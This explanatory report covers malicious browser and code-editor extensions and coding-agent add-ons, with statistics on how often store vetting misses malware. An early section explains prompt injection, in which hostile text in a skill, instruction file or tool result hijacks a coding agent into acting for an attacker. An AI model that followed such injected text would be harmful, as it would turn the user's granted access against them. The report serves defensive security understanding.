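# Developer tool plugins as a way to hijack coding agents

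## How extensions and coding-agent add-ons are distributed and run

Extensions are third-party programs that add functions to a web browser or code editor, such as ad blocking or support for another programming language. Users get them from online stores called registries, such as the Chrome Web Store and the Visual Studio Marketplace, which serves Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Developers now also install add-ons for coding agents, AI systems that read and edit code and run commands on a developer's behalf. A malicious extension or add-on can steal from the developer directly or hijack the agent, making it act for an attacker instead of its user.

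Developers' machines are worth attacking. Extensions work close to source code, terminals, secrets such as access keys, and the systems that build software, as the operators of the Open VSX registry note in Security Boulevard's *Security at Scale*. Whoever installs an extension trusts its publisher (the account that released it), the registry that stored it, and everyone who wrote the other software it brings along. *UntrustIDE* (Lin, Koishybayev et al., 2024) examined 43,436 VS Code extensions collected in January 2023. It found that 13,655 of them each relied on more than 100 packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, counting the packages that those packages need in turn.

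### From publisher account to running code

Microsoft's *Publishing Extensions* describes how to offer an extension to VS Code users. The programmer signs in with a Microsoft account, creates a publisher identity, and obtains an access token, which works like a password. A command-line tool then packs the code into a single .vsix file, along with a manifest that lists the extension's name, version and requirements, and uploads it. Many projects automate the upload. Microsoft's *Continuous Integration* explains how a build system can hold the token and publish each new version automatically. Anyone else who obtains the token can publish under the same name.

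A publisher can earn a blue check mark by proving ownership of a web domain. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, the mark also shows that the publisher has been in good standing on the Marketplace for at least six months. It does not involve any review of the code. Microsoft separately scans every new extension and every update with several antivirus engines before release. It then signs the package, and VS Code checks the signature at installation. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the Marketplace released, but not that the file is safe.

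Installing an extension takes a click or two. Since version 1.97, VS Code has asked users to confirm that they trust a publisher the first time they install one of its extensions. That confirmation can cover other publishers too, because an extension can install others with it. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) describes two manifest entries that do this, one for a bundle of extensions that install together and one for extensions that the first needs to work. Microsoft warns that users who trust the first publisher also trust the publishers of those dependencies.

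After installation, VS Code automatically updates each enabled extension to the highest version available, by default two hours after publication, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.125* (2026). InfoQ (2026) reports that "trusted publishers" such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI skip the wait. The developer who reviewed version 1.0 of the layout tool has therefore, in practice, also accepted every later version, from whoever controls the account by then. However, automatic updates are off by default for extensions that a user installs by hand from a .vsix file, according to Microsoft's *Extension Marketplace* guide. VS Code also automatically uninstalls extensions that Microsoft has confirmed as malicious and added to a block list.

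Finally, VS Code runs the extension's code when an activation event listed in the manifest occurs, such as opening a file in a certain language, using a command, or starting VS Code. Some extensions contain no code. Lin and colleagues found JavaScript in only 25,402 of their 43,436 extensions. The others changed the editor's appearance or behaviour only through settings, such as a colour theme's list of colours.

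### What the code may do once it runs

Browser and editor extensions look similar in their stores, but editor extensions have much broader access to the user's computer. A Chrome extension must declare the permissions it wants, such as access to the user's tabs, and it runs in a sandbox that restricts what it can reach. VS Code has no such list of permissions, according to a comparison on the developer blog techfordev. Its extensions run in a process called the extension host, which has the same permissions as the editor. They can read and write files, make network requests, start other programs and change project settings.

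VS Code normally runs with the same access as the person who opened it, so in practice an extension can reach whatever that person can. A layout tool, for example, needs to see only one open file, but it can also read the developer's other projects and any keys saved in the home folder, and send them over the network. The installation dialog doesn't show whether a tool uses this access.

VS Code's Workspace Trust feature helps protect developers from hostile projects. When a developer opens a folder, the editor asks whether they trust the folder's authors. If they say no, it enters a restricted mode that limits extensions and disables debugging and automated tasks. Workspace Trust does little about a hostile extension in a project the developer trusts, and Lin and colleagues observe that restricted mode removes the functions people install extensions for.

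### Why different editors use different registries

Microsoft publishes the core source code of VS Code under an open licence, and other companies have used it to build their own editors, such as Cursor and Windsurf, often centred on a coding agent. These editors can run most VS Code extensions, but Microsoft's terms of use (2025) allow customers to install Marketplace offerings only in Microsoft's own products (Visual Studio, VS Code, GitHub Codespaces and Azure DevOps).

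Microsoft has enforced similar limits on individual extensions. In April 2025, its C/C++ extension stopped working in Cursor and in VSCodium, a community build of VS Code, according to an Eclipse Foundation blog post. The clause Microsoft was enforcing had been in the extension's licence since 2020. The foundation has a stake in the dispute because it runs the rival registry, but it grants that Microsoft acted within its rights.

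That rival is Open VSX, an open-source registry for any tool that accepts VS Code extensions. *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (Loungou, 2026) lists Cursor, Windsurf, VSCodium, Amazon's Kiro, Google's Antigravity and IBM's Bob among the registry's users. Open VSX held more than 10,000 extensions from over 6,500 publishers in March 2026, while Microsoft's Marketplace had passed 47,000 extensions by May 2023. Publishers have to sign an agreement with the foundation, but according to a guide by Classmethod, verification is optional and the first upload creates the publisher's namespace, the prefix that marks extensions as theirs.

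Many developers release the same extension in both places. When a developer uses only one, someone else may be able to take the extension's name in the other. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes how several editors recommended extensions by names that others could claim on Open VSX. The editors' makers have since fixed the problem.

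Some editors distribute extensions through their own registries instead of connecting directly to Open VSX. Cursor's *Extension Marketplace Changes* announced that its extension library now drew on Open VSX and that the company would also publish its own versions of many popular extensions. JFrog's *AI Editor Extension Repositories* gives separate registry addresses for Cursor and Devin (formerly Windsurf), while Kiro connects to Open VSX directly. Mirrors can lag behind Open VSX. In a February 2026 support thread, *Extension published recently on Open VSX will not install in IDE*, Cursor's staff attributed a failed installation to their mirror, which had apparently not picked up an extension released three days before.

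A copy's contents can also differ from the original's. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that it serves its marketplace from a cache, a store of ready copies. Cursor users receive whatever file is in that cache, so they depend on the publisher, Open VSX and Cursor's own servers. A careful publisher can protect only the first of these.

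### What a coding agent reads

A coding agent consists of a large language model and a program around it. The program sends the model text, and the model replies with either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back, repeating this until the task is done. Developers can install some agents as ordinary editor extensions. One is Anthropic's Claude Code, which appears in Cursor's marketplace, as Cursor's *Security notice* of October 2026 shows.

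A model's context is all the text it is given when it decides what to do next. It starts with the vendor's standing instructions and the developer's request, and soon grows to include the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and the descriptions of its tools. Much of this added text comes from people the developer doesn't know. The model has to work out which parts express its user's wishes and which are only material to work on, and it can get this wrong. A prompt injection occurs when a model follows text from an outside source as if its user had written it.

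Developers also add to the agent's context on purpose. The simplest way is with an instruction file, which is kept in a project or user folder and which the agent reads as standing guidance, such as how to run the project's tests. A project's instruction file is distributed with its code, so a developer who downloads someone else's project may also download guidance for their own agent.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. It might let the agent search a company's database or read its bug reports. The server's tool descriptions and results both enter the agent's context. The page for Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.145* on the VS Code website now links to a registry of MCP servers as well as one for extensions. Cursor has separate marketplaces for editor extensions and agent add-ons,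 which it calls plugins.

### Skills

A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Microsoft's *Agent Skills* documentation describes the same kind of package. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The file opens with metadata that includes at least a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, in any format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

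These parts load in stages, to save space in the context:

- At startup the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
- When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens.
- The agent opens further files, or runs scripts, only when it needs them.

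Agents load a skill's description into the model's context in every session, even if the skill is never used. The specification also has an experimental field where a skill's author can list tools as pre-approved, though support varies by agent.

Skills have spread much faster than any means of tracking them. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of public skills at 1.43 million, nine times as many as three months before. A user can learn little about a skill's origin from its name, since 58.73% of the skills studied shared theirs with at least one other. Few declared a version. About 22% relied on outside services such as MCP servers, 15% on software packages and 9% on other skills, but the format has no standard place to declare these dependencies. The paper also cites a complaint from Claude Code users that people pass skills on as plain copies, which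 lose the link to their source. A copied skill may have no unique name, version number or way to receive fixes, all of which an editor extension has.

### Hostile code and hostile text

A malicious add-on can do harm through code that it runs or through text that an agent reads, and the defences against them differ. Hostile code runs with the user's access and needs no AI system. Once it starts, only limits enforced by the operating system or a sandbox can restrict it. Hostile text causes harm only if an agent reads and follows it, using access that the user granted for legitimate work. Whether the agent does damage depends on the model, what else is in the context, and whether the agent must ask before it acts. Such text can also reach an agent from a web page or a bug report, without anything being installed.

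One package can contain both instructions and code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a harmless example, a skill for working with PDF documents. Its folder holds the main instructions, a separate file on filling in forms, and a Python script that lists the fields in a form. When a user asks for help with a form, the agent matches the request to the skill's description, then reads the main instructions and the file about forms. It can then run the script.

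The written files shape what the agent decides to do, while the script runs as code. Anthropic points out that the script can run without its contents ever entering the context, which saves space but means the model may never have read the code it runs. The effect of tampering with the advice on forms would depend on how the model responded, whereas a tampered script would take effect as soon as it ran, however sensible the model was. Anthropic therefore warns that both instructions and code can cause harm, and advises users to read every bundled file in a skill from a less trusted source before they use it. For this skill, that means checking the written instructions as carefully as the Python code.

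## How often malicious browser extensions pass store review

Registries vet extensions by checking them for malware and rule violations, both before and after publishing them. Most research on vetting concerns the Chrome Web Store, because it is much larger than its rivals and publishes a reason for some of its removals, which the Firefox and Microsoft Edge stores do not. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, February 2026) reports that Chrome's store had nearly 200,000 extensions in December 2025, compared with fewer than 57,000 for Firefox and 28,000 for Edge.

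There are several ways to measure how often malicious extensions pass review. Suppose a store receives 10,000 extensions, 1,000 of them malicious, and its reviewers stop 950 of those and approve the rest. The 50 that get through are 5% of the malicious submissions but only about half a percent of the 9,050 extensions on offer. The share of users who install one could be lower still, or much higher if one of the 50 becomes popular. The harm also depends on the exposure window, the time between a malicious version becoming available and its removal, which could be an hour or several years.

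All of these measures depend on someone recognising that an extension is malicious. Researchers who study removed extensions see only the ones that Google or someone else caught, and they have to count every undiscovered one as harmless. Automated detectors have the same problem. The classifiers in *It's not Easy* (2025), for example, were trained on 7,140 extensions that Google had flagged as malicious.

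### Google's study of 2015

Google's staff can count the extensions that its store rejects, which outsiders never see. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes WebEval, a system that Google built to identify malicious extensions in its store. Over three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all submissions. The paper reports a 96.5% detection rate for WebEval and says that Google removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation.

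The 10% figure counts attempts to publish malware, whether or not they succeeded. Fewer than 100 malicious extensions escaped immediate detection, about 1% of those Google eventually found, but they reached more than 50 million Chrome users.

The 96.5% detection rate also needs some caution because it leaves out any malicious extensions that both WebEval and Google's other checks missed. The authors were assessing their own employer's system, and their results are more than ten years old. No later study in this section has comparable data on submissions.

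### Three years of removals

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, studied the store from outside. Google does not archive the extensions it deletes, so they turned to ChromeStats, a service that has copied the store's listings once a day since July 2020. They looked for what they called security-noteworthy extensions, in three categories:

- 10,426 extensions that Google removed for containing malware between July 2020 and May 2023
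- 15,404 that Google removed in the same period for violating its policies
- 184 with vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit, which came from an earlier study and whose developers mostly seem to have meant well

Another 226,762 extensions with no known problems were in the store during the period. By these counts, Google later removed as malware about 4% of all extensions available at any point in those three years.

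The researchers then added up the users of the security-noteworthy extensions and got about 346 million, including 280 million users of malware. Someone with two such extensions is counted twice, which the researchers had no way to correct. The total also leaves out anyone who deleted a malicious extension well before its removal, because the store's user numbers cover only browsers active in the previous seven days and the researchers used the number at the time of removal. The first error raises the total and the second lowers it, and it is hard to say which is larger.

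A quarter of the malicious extensions had more than 5,000 users, while most Chrome extensions have fewer than 100. Ratings did not help users spot the malicious ones. About half had no ratings, and the rest had a median of 4.997 out of 5, practically the same as harmless extensions.

Malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. In the worst case, Google found malware in TeleApp in June 2022, eight and a half years after its last update in December 2013. Hsu and colleagues treat these times as lower bounds, since an extension may already have been malicious before its last update.

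The method could also overstate the exposure window for some extensions. Chrome's older extension format, which almost 62% of extensions still used in July 2023, let extensions download outside resources while they ran. An extension might therefore have become harmful long after its last update.

The starting date matters even more for extensions that turn malicious late. Windows Central's *Millions of users were unknowingly tracked* describes a seven-year campaign in which an update turned Chrome and Edge extensions into spyware, affecting more than 4.3 million users. Counting from the day such an extension first appeared would include years in which it did no harm.

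### How 25 minutes and 380 days can both be true

Jagpal and colleagues' figure of 25 minutes and Hsu and colleagues' figure of 380 days describe different populations of malware. The 25 minutes is a median for all the malware that Google detected, including everything it caught shortly after submission. ChromeStats visits the store only once a day and would usually miss an extension that lasted 25 minutes, so the 380 days is an average for the malware that survived long enough for an outsider to see it.

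Suppose that in the imaginary store above, the 950 malicious extensions disappear within an hour and the other 50 stay for a year. The median time in the store for all 1,000 is then under an hour. A researcher with a daily archive would see little besides the 50 and correctly report an average of about a year for the extensions in the archive.

Two smaller differences widen the gap. A few very old extensions like TeleApp can raise an average but barely affect a median, and one team measured from an extension's creation while the other measured from its last update. The studies also cover different years, and Google's vetting may have become slower in between, or attackers better at passing it, but we can't tell from these two numbers alone.

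### Copies of extensions that Google had already removed

In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) tested whether the Chrome Web Store catches copies of extensions that Google has already removed. Such copies should be easy to catch. They copied the store daily from March 2020 to March 2024, collecting 366,617 extensions and the labels Google attaches to those it takes down. By the end, 52% of the extensions had left the store, and Google had taken down 79% of those that left.

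The team built a tool, SimExt, to find extensions that behave alike. It lists each extension's settings and the browser functions its code calls, and a language model converts the list into numbers. SimExt then groups extensions whose numbers are close together. In a test on 220 pairs of extensions that the researchers had compared by hand, it classified 83.2% correctly.

The researchers treated as suspect every group of extensions in which Google had taken down at least one. Of the 100,957 extensions in these groups, Google had taken down 72% and publishers had withdrawn 11%. The remaining 17%, or 17,021 extensions, were still available. About 86% of the extensions in the suspect groups had appeared after the first one that Google took down, so the researchers concluded that Google does not learn enough from its own decisions about the store.

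Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot tools with identical background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. According to eWeek's *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail*, another extension left the store in February 2025, and an identical copy appeared there under a new identifier within two weeks.

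Most of the extensions counted in the 86% broke much milder rules than the ban on malware. In the 65 largest groups, 83% were tools that replace the page in a new browser tab, typically with wallpaper of a football team or a film. Google banned near-duplicates of this kind in June 2021.

Resembling a banned extension does not prove that an extension breaks the rules, and the researchers call the assumption that it does a strong one. One suspect group consisted mostly of harmless-looking apps that open a single website on a public display, and 717 of its 878 members were still available.

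Moreno and colleagues also measured how long the extensions stayed in the store after the offending version was released. The median for those labeled as malware was 282 days. Of all the extensions Google removed for any reason, only 13% were gone within a month, and 59% stayed for more than a year. Hsu and colleagues used a different method, but both teams found that the malware visible to outsiders typically stayed in the store for many months.

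### Labels and antivirus engines

Google labelled 5,647 of the extensions in this collection as malware. Moreno and colleagues looked them up on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. Only 83, about 1%, triggered a warning from any engine.

The 99% figure mostly reflects extensions that antivirus software had never scanned. The researchers searched VirusTotal for existing reports, and it had never received 95% of the files. Of the 270 files it had received, at least one engine had flagged 83, or 31%. That rate is still poor, but the main finding is that antivirus companies had seen hardly any of the malware that Google was removing. An employer who checked staff browsers against VirusTotal would have learned almost nothing about these extensions.

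Google's labels also have problems. In some groups of almost identical extensions, Google labelled some as malware, others as policy violations and others as minor policy violations. The researchers also inspected 90 malware-labelled extensions that each had at least 100,000 installs and were missing from VirusTotal. Many tracked their users, and four stole Facebook access tokens, but the researchers found no clear reason for the label on 29 of the 90. Google may have had evidence that they lacked, but any count based on its labels probably includes some extensions that others would call harmless.

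Chaudhry and colleagues found that 72% of 216,299 extensions missing from the Chrome store had no published reason for removal, and only 3% were labelled malware. An outsider can't tell whether Google or the publisher removed the unlabelled ones. The labels also change over time. The researchers identified 104 extensions that returned to the store after being removed for malware. One extension left and came back several times between November 2022 and July 2024, and Google labelled it malware only in March 2025, eight months after it last left.

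### The same extension in two stores

Chrome and Edge share most of their underlying code, so a publisher can offer nearly the same extension in both stores, but each store does its own vetting. Chaudhry and colleagues examined what happened on Edge after Google removed an extension from Chrome's store for malware.

The researchers started with 6,000 pairs of Chrome and Edge extensions that ChromeStats had matched by details such as names and descriptions, using data from June 2022 to March 2025. In 79 pairs, Google had at some point labelled the Chrome extension as malware. The researchers compared the code of the two versions, then installed and inspected the closest matches by hand. They confirmed malicious behaviour in 13 Edge extensions. Eleven of these were still available in March 2025, with almost 134,000 users, and had stayed on Edge for an average of 551 days after Google removed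 their Chrome counterparts.

One malicious extension was a screen recorder, advertised to "privacy-conscious users", that collected Facebook cookies and sent them to an outside server every two days. Google removed it from Chrome in August 2024, but it remained on Edge for more than a year and received two updates.

In December 2025 the researchers reported seven extensions that were still malicious and still available. Microsoft confirmed and removed five of them within a day of the report, so for those five at least, the earlier delay can't have come from difficulty in judging the code.

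The eleven cases come from only 79 pairs, and roughly one pair in six contained confirmed malware on Edge. The true total is probably higher, since ChromeStats can't match extensions whose listings differ too much. The 551 days exclude the time before Google acted, so Edge users may have been exposed for much longer.

### Extensions that pose as AI tools

When a new kind of product becomes popular, attackers can name malicious extensions after it. In *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks collected 5,551 Chrome extensions with AI-related words in their names or descriptions, released between 1 January and 15 September 2025. They screened the extensions by publisher history, code and network traffic, reviewed the suspicious ones by hand, and found 154 malicious extensions that nobody had reported before.

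The 154 malicious extensions make up 2.8% of the collection, not counting any that others had already exposed. A few operators can heavily influence such rates. The researchers traced one extension to a campaign of at least 68 extensions and another to a campaign of 75, but they do not report how many of these were among the 154.

The researchers added 187 malicious extensions from earlier public reports, for a total of 341, and classed 29 of them as related to generative AI. They attribute all 29 to their own detections in one passage, but credit more than half to earlier reports in their list. The 29 are therefore best read as examples from the combined set, and dividing them by 5,551 would not give a meaningful rate.

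Several of the examples imitated well-known products. One, called Perplexity Search, sent whatever a user typed in the address bar to an unrelated server before passing it on to the real Perplexity, so the user got a normal answer and had no reason to suspect anything. Another, Manus AI | Free AI Assistant, stayed in the store for about three months in 2025.

Some extensions are harder to classify. Supersonic AI, an email assistant with 26 users, sent the text of messages to its maker's server to write replies and summaries. Seetharam and colleagues count this as data theft, and note that it happened even when the user only opened an email. But an honest email assistant also has to send messages to a server if its model runs there. Whether such an extension is malicious depends on what it tells users and what its maker does with the text, and neither is visible in the code. Careful reviewers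 could therefore disagree on how many extensions are malicious, particularly among AI tools.

### Google's figure of under 1%

In June 2024, Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* stated that "less than 1% of all installs" from the Chrome Web Store in 2024 had been found to include malware. It also said that machine-learning systems examine every extension before publication, and then an employee looks at its images, description and public policies. Google may review the code more thoroughly if either step raises concerns. After publication, Google keeps monitoring extensions and can disable dangerous ones in browsers that already have them.

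The figure does not contradict the studies, because it measures something else:

| Source | Period | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagpal and colleagues | Three years to 2015 | Nearly 10% | Malicious extensions among all submissions |
| Hsu and colleagues | July 2020 to May 2023 | About 4% | Extensions removed as malware among all that appeared in the store |
| Moreno and colleagues | March 2020 to March 2024 | 282 days | Median time in the store for malware |
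| Chaudhry and colleagues | June 2022 to March 2025 | 11 extensions, 551 days | Malware still on Edge, and the average time since its removal from Chrome |
| Seetharam and colleagues | January to September 2025 | 2.8% | Newly discovered malicious extensions among AI-themed releases |
| Google | 2024, up to June | Under 1% | Installs found to include malware |

A store can have malware in several percent of its extensions but under 1% of its installs, because a few very popular extensions account for most installs. The share of installs is arguably more relevant to users, but Google did not publish the number of installs, and even 1% could be a large number. According to Hsu and colleagues, Chrome extensions had over 1.6 billion active users in 2023, adding up the users of each extension, and 1% of that would be over 16 million.

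Google's figure also counts only the malware it had found when it published the figure in June 2024, less than six months into the year it covered. If malware that outsiders can see typically stays in the store for about nine months, Google would not yet have found much of what people installed that spring. The final share for 2024 could therefore be higher, and Google's post does not say whether the company would revise it.

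Hsu and colleagues' total of 280 million malware users accumulated over almost three years, while the 1.6 billion figure describes a single moment, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the share of users who had malware.

### Discoveries in 2026

Security companies and journalists have continued to report large groups of malicious extensions. *Security Warning Issued As 100+ Chrome Extensions Get Caught Stealing Data* (Harper, April 2026) described 108 Chrome extensions from five publishers. They worked as advertised but had been malicious from the start, so all 108 were already malicious when the store approved them.

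In June, Microsoft removed 119 extensions from the Edge store. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft takes down over 100 malicious Edge extensions hiding malware in images*, put their downloads since 2021 at 2.6 million. According to Paganini (2026), in *StegoAd*, the operation had run in the store for at least two years.

The largest of these discoveries came in October. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*, reported that 319 extensions with 13.4 million installs had been sending users' searches through servers the operators controlled.

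These reports show that malicious extensions still reach both stores in large numbers. They aren't enough to tell whether vetting is getting better or worse, because each covers only the extensions that one investigation linked to each other. A rise in discoveries could mean more malware or more people looking for it.

The totals also don't measure how much harm each extension does. Zanki's *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (August 2026) reported a much smaller group, 18 extensions for Chrome and one for Edge. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) puts their reach at 80,000 users, less than a hundredth of the installs in the search scheme. But these extensions stole passwords and emptied cryptocurrency wallets, so a victim could lose far more to one of them than to a redirected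 search.

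## How often malicious editor extensions reach developers

Researchers have studied editor extensions much less than browser extensions, and the figures for editor extensions are easier to misread. *Developers Are Victims Too*, the broadest survey of VS Code's Marketplace, contains three percentages that could be mistaken for the share of malicious extensions: 5.6%, 1.6% and 0.05%. The 0.05% figure comes closest to measuring malware, although the abstract gives 5.6%.

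### One antivirus engine or four

The researchers downloaded new extensions from the Marketplace every day from 15 July to 16 October 2023, collecting 52,880 in total. They first examined the extensions without running them (static analysis) by searching the code for risky functions, reading each manifest, comparing the bundled packages with a list of known vulnerabilities, and submitting every extension to VirusTotal. They then ran 2,698 extensions (dynamic analysis) in a modified copy of VS Code that recorded what each one did and which servers it contacted. They chose most of these because the extensions could make network connections.

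VirusTotal's engines often give different results for the same file, so researchers have to decide how many alarms to require before they call it malicious. The paper required four, following earlier research on antivirus labels, but it also published the results for lower thresholds:

| Engines raising an alarm | Extensions | Share of 52,880 | Installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 835 | 1.58% | 122,489,729 |
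| At least 2 | 163 | 0.31% | 1,840,317 |
| At least 3 | 62 | 0.12% | 693,147 |
| At least 4 | 26 | 0.049% | 385,408 |

The 835 extensions are 1.58% of the 52,880, or about one in 63. The 26 are 0.049%, or about one in 2,000. The number of installs falls even faster. The 672 extensions that only one engine flagged account for 98.5% of the installs in the top row, so a single false alarm about a popular extension could add millions to the total.

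Microsoft warns publishers in *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) that obfuscated code, which is deliberately hard to read, is more likely to cause a false alarm.

A strict threshold reduces false alarms but does nothing about malware that the engines miss. In Moreno and colleagues' study, the engines missed most of the Chrome malware that VirusTotal had received. If they are no better at detecting malicious editor extensions, many would be missing from the table. The 26 extensions are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total, though they were flagged and not individually confirmed as malicious.

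The table also covers only one version of each extension. Of the 835 flagged extensions, 667 had older versions that the researchers could check, and 102 of those had at least one that was malicious.

The dynamic analysis added little to the count. The researchers used VirusTotal to check 72 network addresses and 493 domains that the extensions had contacted, and at least four engines flagged eight of the domains. Eight extensions, with a total of 6,239 installs, had contacted these domains. The only sensitive information they sent was search terms, which went to one of the eight domains.

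### What makes up the 5.6%

The 5.6% is 2,969 of 52,880 extensions. Of these, 2,620, or 88%, are counted because they contain a software package with a publicly known vulnerability. Their developers may be honest and have just failed to update a package. These extensions aren't "compromised" either, since that word normally means an attacker has already got in.

The other 349 extensions were included for various reasons. Only 34 were included because antivirus engines flagged the extension or a domain it contacted. The paper also counts 14 extensions that read login keys or cloud access tokens, which it regards as the most severe threat, although an extension can read a key without stealing it. Another 60 switched off the check that confirms a server's identity on an encrypted connection. This is dangerous, but a careless programmer might do it to get rid of an error message.

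Another 108 extensions sent source code over the internet, 78 of them to large language models. Many developers install AI coding tools for this purpose, so the better complaint is that the Marketplace pages for 27 of the 78 gave little information about who received the code.

The 2,969 figure is also a sum of the paper's categories, so it counts an extension in two categories twice. The abstract refers to "suspicious behavior", which is already a strong term for an outdated package, and the discussion section calls the 6% "likely malicious", which the paper's own data don't support.

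The number of extensions counted as vulnerable also depends heavily on the method. *Developers Are Victims Too* found known vulnerabilities in about 5% of its sample. Lin and colleagues collected extensions from the same Marketplace some months earlier. Among the 15,185 extensions for which they could determine the exact version of every package used, 64% relied on a package with a critical security warning. They used a different list of warnings and also checked those packages' own dependencies. Their method would have made the 5.6% several times higher, even with no more malicious extensions.

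### Flaws in honest extensions

Lin and colleagues assumed that extension developers are not malicious and asked whether an outsider could exploit their mistakes. They looked mainly for code injection, in which an extension runs an outsider's data as code.

The team wrote 12 rules for a code-analysis tool and used it to trace data through the 25,402 extensions that contained code. Each rule linked a place where an outsider could supply data, such as a project's settings, to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. Under one rule, 2,213 extensions both read project settings and ran commands, and in 389 of them data could flow from the settings to a command.

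The researchers then inspected the 27 most popular of the 389 by hand and demonstrated a working attack on seven. Five others were clearly safe. The rest had hard-to-read code, were no longer maintained or available, or could not be confirmed as safe or vulnerable.

Across all 12 rules, the team confirmed code-injection flaws in 21 extensions, which together had more than 6 million installs. One of them, git-graph, had 5.1 million. It displays a project's history and used a value from the project's settings to decide which program to run, so a hostile project could make it run a program the attacker chose.

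Dividing 21 by 25,402 does not give a vulnerability rate, because the researchers mostly tested popular extensions and left many possible flaws unchecked. The installs are also heavily concentrated in one extension, git-graph, without which the total would be about a million.

A malicious extension can act as soon as it runs, but a flawed one does no harm until somebody exploits it. In these cases, that usually required the developer to open a hostile project and tell VS Code to trust it. A registry should remove a malicious extension, but an honest author can repair a flawed one. Lin and colleagues reported the flaws in all 21 extensions to their authors. Six confirmed the problem, and three of them released a fix. Many extensions may have nobody to fix them, since 40% of those in the study had not been updated in more than two years.

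*Developers Are Victims Too* describes a demonstration extension, built by its researchers, that could exploit vulnerable packages inside other installed extensions. This matters less than it may appear to, because an attacker who has persuaded a developer to install a malicious extension already has all of that developer's access.

### ExtensionTotal's 229 million installs

In June 2024, the team behind the scanning tool ExtensionTotal reported a much more alarming count of 1,283 extensions that contained "known malicious dependencies" and had 229 million installs between them. Their post is now on the website of the security company Koi. SC Media put the install figure in its headline, *VSCode extensions with malicious code installed 229M times*, and named the researchers as Amit Assaraf, Itay Kruk and Idan Dardikman.

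The count came from Google's OSV Scanner, which compares the packages in a piece of software with a public database of known ordinary vulnerabilities and malicious packages. The post doesn't explain how the team separated the two, or say whether anyone checked that the suspect code was present and could run.

The 1,283 extensions averaged about 178,000 installs each, compared with about 55,000 for the whole Marketplace, where the median was 500. Lin and colleagues found that popular extensions tend to include more packages, which gives a scanner more chances to find a match. Much of the 229 million total could therefore come from popular extensions that matched because they include many packages, without any attack on the people who installed them.

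Some of the post's other indicators were even broader. The team counted 8,161 extensions whose code contained a fixed network address, 1,452 that ran an unknown program, and 2,304 that listed another publisher's code repository as their own. Harmless extensions can do all of these things. The researchers later clarified that none of the indicators proves malice and that the extensions "most likely are not" malicious. They argued that the situation would be serious even if only 5% were. Five percent of the 1,283 would be about 64 extensions, but the 5% was hypothetical.

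The same post also gives a figure closer to the four-engine count. VirusTotal had flagged 145 extensions "with high confidence", or about 0.24% of the roughly 60,000 then on the Marketplace. This is about five times the share in *Developers Are Victims Too*, but the post doesn't state how many engines had to flag an extension, so we can't tell from the two shares whether malware had become more common.

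The team had a commercial reason to stress the danger. The post promotes ExtensionTotal, which was free, and Koi now sells companies a service for controlling what their staff install from such marketplaces. This doesn't make the findings false, but the few excerpts the team published from extensions that looked plainly malicious are much better evidence than the figure of 1,283. One of these extensions was a supposed code beautifier that gave an outsider remote control of the computer. The researchers reported these extensions to Microsoft.

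### What Microsoft removes

Microsoft can inspect every extension on the Marketplace and has the final say on removal. On 11 June 2025, it announced that it had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code since January and removed 110 of them. Users had reported more than 100 extensions over the same period.

Microsoft removed 110 of the 136 extensions it reviewed, or 81%, but that share reflects how it chose them more than how common such extensions are on the Marketplace. The post doesn't give the number of extensions available or submitted. It's also unclear from the post whether the 136 include uploads that Microsoft's first scan blocked before publication. If the Marketplace had about 60,000 extensions, the ExtensionTotal team's figure from a year earlier, Microsoft removed slightly under 0.2% of them in a little over five months.

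Microsoft has also removed extensions by mistake. In February 2025 it took down Material Theme – Free, which had nearly 4 million installs, banned its developer, and uninstalled the theme from users' editors. Two weeks later it restored the theme and apologised for a false positive, according to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*. In an update to Koi's *A Wolf in Dark Mode*, the researchers who had reported the theme welcomed the restoration but still said that a package the developer had removed was malicious.

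This one theme had about ten times as many installs as all 26 extensions that met the four-engine rule combined. Any total based on installs could therefore be largely determined by whether a researcher counts the theme as malware. Microsoft has not said whether its 110 removals include the theme.

Security companies see only some of the malicious extensions that Microsoft sees. ReversingLabs (2025) detected 27 malicious VS Code extensions in 2024 and 105 in the first ten months of 2025, which is still fewer than Microsoft had removed by June. As with the browser discoveries, the rise may partly reflect better detection.

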